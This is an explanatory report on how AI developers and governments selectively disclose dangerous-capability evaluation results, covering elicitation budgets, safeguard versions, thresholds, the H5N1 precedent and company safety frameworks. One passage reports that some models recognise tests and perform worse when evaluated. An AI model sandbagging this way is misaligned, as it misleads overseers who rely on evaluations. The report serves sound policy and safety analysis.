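# Selective disclosure of dangerous-capability evaluations by AI developers and governments

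## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and where their results can be held back

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, as do independent testing organisations and government institutes. The results can affect whether a developer releases a model, who gets access to it and what safeguards surround it. The public learns of the results mainly through the model report (also called a system card or model card), which a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. Selective disclosure means publishing some results or details and not others, which may protect the public or favour the publisher.

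*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, distinguishes what a model can do from its propensity to use that capability harmfully. These evaluations measure only capability. A high score means that a model could help cause harm if someone misused it or if it escaped control, but does not show how likely either is. The paper lists nine worrying capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and political strategy.

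Four kinds of evaluation matter most in this report. Biological and chemical evaluations check whether a model can supply knowledge that a would-be weapon maker lacks. They often use questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and sometimes uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Cyber evaluations test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Autonomy evaluations measure the length and complexity of the tasks a model can finish alone, including earning money, renting computers and copying itself. AI-research evaluations measure how much of the work of building new AI systems a model can do.

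OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the main Western developers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent Chinese ones. Outside evaluators test models they did not build. They include METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that models can complete alone; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Irregular, a security company. The British government has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), and the US Commerce Department has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025).

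### From the test to the public page

A developer that has just trained a model might want to know whether the model could attack a company's network without human help. It could build a practice network in which an attacker must complete 20 steps in order, and give the model ten attempts. Real tests are similar. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

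The developer's safety team first chooses which harm to test, usually from the list of risks in the company's own safety policy. It must also decide who the imagined attacker is and how well the target is defended. The evaluation produces no result for harms the team leaves out, and its result for a given harm depends on how difficult the team makes the test. The British network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that company policies often fail to specify whether they assume a novice or an expert attacker, and warned that tests which neglect the expert may underestimate the risk.

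The next choice is which version of the model to test. A pre-mitigation result describes the model before the developer adds safeguards such as refusals and filters, and a post-mitigation result describes it afterwards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines the pre-mitigation model strictly, as one that refuses no request. Sometimes no such version exists because the developer trained the model to be useful and to refuse at the same time. The developer then has to build a "helpful-only" version for the test. The developer also controls who can access the pre-mitigation model. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed industry practice in early 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation models, so independent pre-mitigation results were rare.

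The timing of a test also affects its result, because a model keeps changing during training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview finished the same 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a later snapshot finished it in 6 of 10. A developer that tests an early snapshot and releases a later one can publish accurate results that don't describe the released model.

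The testers then have to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. It covers the wording of prompts, the tools the model may use, extra training, and the amount of computing the model may use on each attempt, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough, because further improvement is always possible. When testing stops therefore depends on the testers' judgment, deadline and budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to avoid underestimating its models through prompting, extra training and tools. The company never tied that promise to the effort an actual attacker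 would make, so it gave no way to check whether it had kept the promise.

What drops out at this step is every success that would have come with more effort. These leave no trace in the records.

Scoring comes next, and a raw score means little without a baseline, a comparison figure that usually comes from people attempting the same task. The testers decide which people to recruit and how to count their results. Good baselines are expensive. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In the invented test, five professional security testers try the practice network and four finish, in a median of nine hours. If the report gives the nine hours but not how many people finished, or calls the five "experts" without saying in what, a reader can't tell how impressive the model's score is.

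Chance also affects the results. A model whose true success rate is 30% will succeed in fewer than 3 of 10 attempts about 38% of the time. If the developer runs the set of ten twice and reports only the lower result, the probability of reporting fewer than 3 successes rises to about 62%, without the developer falsifying anything.

The developer now compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government says stronger precautions apply. Suppose the invented company's policy sets the threshold at 3 completed attacks in 10. Company leaders wrote that policy and can change it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for model reports, asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. A developer that sets the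 threshold after seeing the result can easily place it just above the score. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* observed that most company policies compare a new model with AI systems already available, rather than with people or with tools that use no AI. By that comparison, each model may add only a little danger to the one before, while the total danger grows steadily. The developer can also leave out the score at this step and report only that the model is "below our threshold".

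In the invented company, different people handle the three remaining steps. The safety team writes a draft. Lawyers, security staff and senior managers review it, and an outside evaluator that ran part of the test may have to clear its own text with them. Executives set the publication date, normally the day the product comes out. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers typically write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules. They ask developers to state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and to report any notable disagreement over what the results mean. The company can cut both from a draft, along with the prompts, the token budget, the number of runs or the entire test, without changing the headline figures.

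### One model, four results

The table gives the invented model's results under two choices that its developer controls, the version and the token budget.

| Attacks completed, out of 10 | 2 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Post-mitigation version | 0 | 1 |
| Pre-mitigation version | 0 | 5 |

The model refuses most of the time when safeguards are on. With a small budget, it runs out of tokens around the middle of the attack, even if it doesn't refuse. Only the model without safeguards and with the large budget crosses the threshold of 3. A developer could publish any of the other three figures, describe it accurately, and still leave readers thinking the model is harmless.

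Real measurements show gaps of a similar size. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with Irregular, found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. An average attempt at the larger budget cost around $10, so the price of a single attempt is no great obstacle to a developer or an attacker, and the expense comes from running many tasks many times. AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, measured cyber tasks by how long they take an expert. At an 80% success rate, one recent model could do tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million.

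Larger budgets do not always matter this much. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Raising the budget from the usual published level to a far higher one added about 12 percentage points on very hard mathematics problems, but only 0.3 points on medical conversations. On the cyber challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. A score that is still rising at the cap is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a reader can recognise it as one only if the report gives scores at several budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, concludes more generally that a capability claim that does not explain how the model was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration.

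Testing only the guarded or only the unguarded version of a model can mislead, as Bowen and colleagues illustrated in a small study of four models from 2024. They estimated dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and willingness to help from 39 open-ended questions that a filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored highest on knowledge, with 70–75% correct, against 55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and each of the other three with 10–15%. Someone who saw only the compliance figures would group o1 with Claude and Gemini, while someone who saw only the knowledge scores would group it with GPT-4o. In fact, o1 combines dangerous knowledge with fairly strong refusals, which calls for its own precautions, especially against theft of the model and methods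 of getting round the refusals. The numbers are rough because the researchers had no access to unguarded versions and had to infer knowledge from questions innocuous enough for the guarded ones to answer.

One reason to publish scores for a model both with and without safeguards is that the version without them does not always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues note that in OpenAI's report, the post-mitigation o1 beat the pre-mitigation version on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals can also damage performance.

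### Five outcomes that look alike from outside

Suppose the invented developer's model report gives no figure for the unguarded model at the large budget. The developer may never have run that test. It may have run it, seen a result of 5 of 10, and reported nothing. It may have reported in part, publishing the zero from the guarded model. It may plan to report late, weeks after customers start using the product. Or it may have sent the full table to a government institute but kept it from the public.

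These five histories can lead to identical public reports on the day of release. Bowen and colleagues found real cases in March 2025. Meta's public account of its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 was a single sentence saying that the company had detected no meaningful uplift for malicious actors. It did not say whether the tested model had its safeguards on. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation at all, so the company may have run no tests, or it may have run them and not reported the results. Measurement is needed to establish how common such gaps are, but each calls for a different remedy. Requiring developers to publish results would not make them run missing tests, and requiring tests would not make them release results they had withheld. Where a government already has the full results, more testing would add little, and the dispute is over what the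 public may see.

### Withholding and error

"Selective disclosure" has two meanings. In the protective sense, evaluators leave out material that could help someone do harm, such as a working method of attack. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, official guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists selective disclosure among its good practices, alongside a default of maximum transparency. In the self-serving sense, a publisher reports only the findings that make it look good. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of reporting only the results of models with their safeguards already in place. In the invented test, the developer could delete every technical detail of the attack and still print "5 of 10, above our threshold". If it also deletes that line and cites security as the reason, it is withholding the finding as well as the hazardous details, though its staff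 may sincerely believe that the finding itself is dangerous.

Both meanings concern secrecy, in which a true result exists but the public does not learn it. Distortion occurs when the public, or the institution that did the testing, comes to believe a false result. Secrecy can cause distortion, as when readers see an accurate score of zero for the guarded model and conclude that the model underneath is harmless. Distortion can also occur when nobody hides anything. For example, if the invented developer had stopped at 2 million tokens, it could have published every file it had, and its staff and the public would still have been wrong about the model.

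The model's own behaviour can have the same effect. Some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If a model performs worse because it recognises a test, the developer is the first to get a false result, and a government institute that repeats the test may get it too. Finding this kind of error takes better testing, because disclosure rules can only bring out results that someone already has.

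## Why results are withheld, and what can be withheld without hiding the finding

Developers and governments have six main reasons for keeping an evaluation result from the public, and most of them are good reasons for withholding part of a report. A full report says that a test took place and gives the verdict (whether the model crossed a threshold), the score, the method, the tasks, and transcripts of the model's output. A publisher can leave out the technical parts and still state its finding, so whether a reason for secrecy is legitimate depends on which parts it covers.

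### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a capable team that hears the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may work out how to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially effective way of doing harm, even if every fact about it is already public. Attackers have many options to consider, and defenders who publish what they fear most help them narrow the search.

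The tasks and transcripts of an AI evaluation can contain data hazards. For example, a biological test may include correct answers to questions about making a weapon. A method section that explains exactly how an attacker would use the model can create an idea hazard. Attention hazards are the main argument for withholding the verdict and score as well, because a would-be attacker who reads that a model did well on a test of dangerous biology knows which model to try.

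That argument is weak once the model is on sale, because anyone can try it and developers advertise their models' skill in biology to scientists. It is stronger for an unreleased model that a hostile state might want to steal. But Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression backfires, because an adversary who notices the secrecy concludes that the secret is valuable. He added that the danger sometimes comes from partial information, and then the remedy is to publish more. He left open whether restriction or openness works better overall, and noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

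### Contamination, detection and trade secrets

Test questions can lose their value once they are public. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen the questions and answers can score well without having the ability being tested. ISED therefore advises evaluators to keep part of every test set private. Because developers could use published questions to generate similar ones for training, it says that only withholding a large share reduces the risk substantially. This justifies withholding the tasks and any transcripts that quote them, but not the scores, which can't help a model pass the test. However, outsiders can't check private questions for bad wording or wrong answer keys. As a partial remedy, ISED suggests that evaluators explain how they built and checked the question set, possibly with invented sample questions, and that impartial outside bodies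 hold the secret portion.

A report can also show attackers what defenders can detect. Developers place filters, called classifiers, around a model to catch dangerous requests. If a report lists the phrasings a classifier caught and the ones it missed, attackers can use the ones it missed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about outside testers, who could learn a classifier's weaknesses and leak them. This is a strong reason to withhold transcripts and the details of successful attacks. It doesn't apply to the score of the unguarded model, which has no classifier to defeat. The overall rate at which the safeguards failed is a harder case, because attackers would learn from a high rate that trying is worthwhile, while customers and governments would learn that the safeguards don't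 work. Publishing the rate after a short delay for repairs would serve both security and disclosure better than withholding it permanently. Some governments go further and keep the benchmark itself classified.

Developers withhold other details to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that an outsider with partial access to a model's internal calculations may be able to work out its size and architecture. Testers who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer can therefore reasonably withhold its training data, design choices and some of the methods it used to raise the model's score, and some disclosure laws allow such redactions. But a competitor learns almost nothing about how to build a model from knowing that the model answered 71% of a set of questions correctly. For outside testers who need to see more, Charnock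 and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries already use.

### Legal liability and fear of a race

Concerns about liability and competition are mainly reasons to withhold the verdict and score, which the public most needs. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave expert-level help with a dangerous virus, and someone later uses the model in an attack. Victims could cite the report as proof that the company knew of the danger, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague sentence. But silence may protect the company less than they hope, because courts can often order it to hand over internal records, and a danger it recorded and concealed will probably look worse than one it published alongside its precautions. Fear of liability might also lead a developer to skip the test entirely. Both responses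 protect the company without making anyone outside it safer.

A more public-spirited argument for withholding results is that publishing them can fuel a race. Bostrom observed that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to replicate it. He also argued that a country with a large military lead may harm itself by advancing quickly, because its discoveries leak and everyone ends up with more destructive weapons. By the same logic, a developer that reports a model capable of weeks of independent AI research may prompt rivals and governments to spend more on catching up. This would justify withholding the result, and perhaps the elicitation methods behind it. But the argument is hard to accept from a company that announces its other capability gains at every product launch. Secrecy can also speed up a race if rivals who can't see a competitor's results assume it is further ahead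 than it is.

### Reporting tiers and the Canadian advice

Developers of advanced AI have proposed their own division between what to publish about biological tests and what to keep private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out the early thinking of the developers that belong to the Forum.

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, scientific field, outline of the method, participants' background, models tested, sample tasks, how the scores were calculated, main findings, limitations |
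| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full description of the feared attack, detailed method, detailed interpretation of the results, elicitation techniques |
| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data, private question sets |

The main findings include accuracy scores and a general level of risk, with and without safeguards. Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted elicitation techniques made public, but there was not enough agreement. As a compromise, a developer might publish how many hours its staff spent on elicitation and keep the techniques private. It could share details of an exploitable weakness more widely once it has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

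The Forum lists several items as public, including the main findings, but marks them as dependent on the result. If a model crosses a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This difference is reasonable because a claim of inability needs outside checking and reveals little that an attacker can use, but it means the public sees more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones.

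A statement that the risk is high, without further details, still discloses the finding. But the Forum also accepts that a finding may be too sensitive to publish at all if it confirms a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness. That exception would hide the finding, and the companies that would apply it also sell the models.

The Forum would widen access only with high confidence that no hazard will follow. The Canadian advice, from ISED, instead makes transparency the default and asks evaluators to decide deliberately what to remove. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need every detail to repair its model. It also names three things to withhold: hazardous datasets, insights from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and questions at risk of contamination. All three concern how the test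 works, and none is a reason to hide the score. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer. The advice is not binding, and because it tells evaluators to remove any feature of a test that could assist malicious actors, a cautious publisher could still withhold a great deal.

### One biological evaluation at three levels of detail

Suppose a developer has 100 private questions about why virology experiments fail. Before the test, it sets its threshold at 75 correct answers. The model without safeguards gets 71. Fifteen virologists with internet access get a median of 64. The shortest report might read:

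> We tested the model for biological risk. It remained below our threshold.

A reader learns the verdict and can check nothing. A longer version could use only the kinds of information that the Forum considers suitable for the public:

> We tested the model without safeguards on 100 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Our staff spent 60 hours improving its prompts and tools. It answered 71 correctly, below the threshold of 75 we had set beforehand. Fifteen virologists with internet access had a median score of 64. With safeguards on, the model answered 3. We did not test whether it helps people in a real laboratory.

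Nobody could make a weapon with this paragraph, but a reader can use it to question the verdict. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the score) runs from about 61% to 79%, which includes the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 75% would score 71 or lower about one time in five. The reader can also see that the model beat the typical expert, and can ask why the developer set its threshold so far above the experts' score. The reader still can't judge whether the questions were good, or whether another team could have got a higher score from the model.

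A third version, for a government institute or vetted researchers, would add a description of the feared attack, the prompts and tools, some of the real questions, and transcripts. These readers could judge whether the questions resemble the obstacles a weapon maker would face, and find out why the model failed 29 questions. If it refused to answer ten because the developer had not fully removed its safeguards, its real ability may be above the threshold. They would need the complete question set to repeat the whole test, but the Forum normally reserves that for the smallest group.

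### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011 a US advisory board tried to have a dangerous finding published without its method. Two teams funded by the US government, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people, and had submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science*. The natural virus rarely infected humans but killed about 60% of those known to have caught it.

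In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that journals publish the general conclusions of experiments on H5N1 avian influenza but leave out the details needed to repeat them. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members said they were unanimous. They wanted the basic result made public because nobody had previously known whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, and governments could now prepare.

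The plan depended on giving the details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, but no system for doing so existed. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the policy researcher John Steinbruner and his collaborators had foreseen the need about five years earlier and told the board, to no effect. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, said working out the distribution was "not our job". Gottron and Shea (2013) write in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* that countries might also have stopped supplying flu samples if the results became secret, because an international agreement links the sharing of samples to the sharing of benefits from the research. In February 2012 an expert meeting at the World Health Organization recommended full publication.

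The board met again in March, with revised manuscripts and a classified security briefing, and reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority judged Fouchier's manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". Michael Osterholm, one of the six, accused officials at the National Institutes of Health of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce the reversal. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), which comes from a centre that Osterholm directed, reports the agency's reply that it had sought the most rigorous review possible. Both journals published modified versions that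 spring and summer. When the first appeared, *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that he doubted anyone would know what to do the next time.

The board easily separated the finding from the method, but its plan failed largely because there was no secure way to share the method with the people who needed it. AI evaluation is better placed here, since government testing institutes can receive restricted results. The comparison is poor in other respects. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish and officials wanted to stop them, so the public knew about the dispute. An AI developer can withhold its own result without anyone outside finding out. The flu papers were also dangerous because of the method they described, whereas the danger in an AI evaluation lies mostly in the model, and a person who can use the model doesn't need the report.

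### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Security researchers have more experience with timed disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, reports each one privately to the software's maker and gives it 90 days to release a repair. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If not, it normally publishes at the deadline, with up to 14 extra days when a repair is imminent. Google's researchers had previously let makers choose the date for more than a decade, but many repairs took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of the flaws reported under the deadline before the details came out. The team compiles this figure itself, but it also publishes the missed deadlines.

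Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has named the maker, the product and the repair deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It lets anyone see how long a repair takes. On 3 November 2026, the team's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 flaws awaiting repair within their deadlines and six that had passed them. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

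A similar public register could show that an AI evaluation had taken place and when its findings were due. The 90-day deadline suits AI evaluations less well, because it only makes sense if someone can repair the flaw. A developer can block a particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards, but it often can't remove the underlying knowledge of biology without damaging useful abilities. If it has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies. Hazardous tasks and transcripts may therefore be as dangerous after 90 days as on the first day.

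Repairs can fall behind even for ordinary software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find software flaws, but withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found because nobody had fixed them yet. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws had been fixed.

Project Zero also has leverage that most AI evaluators lack. It is usually independent of the company whose product is flawed, and it can publish the details of the flaw without permission. A developer that tests its own model faces no such deadline unless someone else imposes one. Such a deadline could cover the verdict and the score, which are usually safe to publish before anything is fixed.

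## How AI developers decide what to publish

A developer that tests its own model also writes most of the rules for reporting the results. It sets them out in a safety framework, a company policy that names the dangers it tests for, the capability thresholds it watches for and the precautions it will take when a model crosses one. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised frameworks but not published them when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* surveyed the field. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to the frameworks, but the companies still write them.

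### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the evaluations and safeguards for every model Anthropic has on public release, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining danger. Unlike a model report, it doesn't accompany each launch. But if a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis at release.

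Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether development or release goes ahead. The same two people thus control the product decision and the public account of its risks. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors, receive the report and the internal criticism after it is approved. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar dangers.

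Anthropic may redact the public version to obey the law, protect trade secrets, prevent misuse or protect someone's privacy, and it does not limit itself to these reasons. It promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. Readers can therefore see where text was redacted but must trust the company about what was removed. Staff can check more, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

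Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report only when two conditions are both met. First, the report must cover a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, which means roughly that the model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Second, the redactions must be so heavy that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic could therefore heavily redact its report on a model that was dangerous in biology but below the research threshold without having to commission a review. The Trust has been able to demand one anyway since April, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), but a review done at the Trust's request may be private.

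The rules for the compulsory review are stricter. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer sees almost everything, including material that Anthropic redacts for commercial reasons, and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. But Anthropic sends the reviewer the report only after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of submitting it to the board, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board sees the report, and may later require this.

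Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Outsiders can use the published list to compare the old and new thresholds, but publication doesn't give them a say in the change.

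The February version changed the policy most. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following them alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, concedes that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise to pause alone, and holds Anthropic responsible for that. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still depend largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

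Anthropic's change log gives some idea of how much that kind of reporting can reveal. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which an internal report had recorded. Outsiders could not easily have extracted this unflattering admission. But Anthropic itself decided how serious the lapses were. It judged the risk to be minimal and loosened the rule it had missed, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six because, it argued, rushed tests would be worse.

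### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives final authority to the chief executive or a designee. Before release, staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper testing. The panel then recommends what to do, but the chief executive or designee can reject its advice or act without it. That person also appoints the panel's members, who serve one-year terms. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

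For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for releasing the model. The evaluations cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the model exceeds the company's "High" threshold, OpenAI also describes its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. The passage on public disclosure sets no publication date and doesn't require OpenAI to mark what it has removed, so a reader may be unable to tell a complete account from a shortened one.

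If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change and remains more protective than the competitor. Similarly, if Anthropic cites competitors to justify going ahead and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must include the comparison in its Risk Report and state how much it influenced the decision.

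In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European law, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it publishes details of its risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model. It also says it will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

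The two documents have different rules for changes. OpenAI's lawyers oversee revisions to the legal document, the board committee sees any material change, and the company publishes the change and its justification within 30 days. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or designee decides on them. The framework sets no deadline for telling the public about changes.

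OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as a model was reaching the framework's highest threshold, Critical. The 2025 version required the company to halt development of any model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a suitably equipped Astra could discover and exploit new flaws in a wide range of well-defended software without human direction.

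OpenAI needed new rules because the old version did not define the safeguards for that level. But it was revising its definition of adequate caution while it had a commercially valuable model waiting for release. Outsiders could judge the result better if OpenAI published the old and new rules side by side and explained each change.

It's also unclear who does the underlying work at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, which leaves open how often the group does so.

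### Google DeepMind and the twelve-company study

The wording of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the company more discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, found that the framework relies heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The study also found that most companies don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas of danger the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But it scored only 12% for governance, which covers decision-making, oversight, audits and openness.

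The researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A missing commitment scored 0%, a partial one with few details 25%, and an exemplary one 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance. Two others checked the scores for consistency.

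| Framework | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

Scores for transparency, which is one part of governance, ranged from 0% to 77%. The bottom row of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest promise that any of the twelve had made on each point. That score exceeds the median by the most in governance, where the gap is 55 percentage points. At least one company has already adopted each of these governance practices, which weakens the excuse that nobody yet knows how to do better. The excuse is more plausible for risk analysis, where even the combined best practices scored only 39%.

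The absolute scores deserve less weight than these gaps. AI companies are young, and the researchers deliberately measured them against industries with decades of experience. They also judged only the text of each framework, so a careful company with a vague policy would score worse than a company that ignored its detailed policy. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Different evidence can also reverse the ranking. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of company behaviour, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is out of date because the study assessed a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

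The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, did not include the thresholds.

### What companies published at launch

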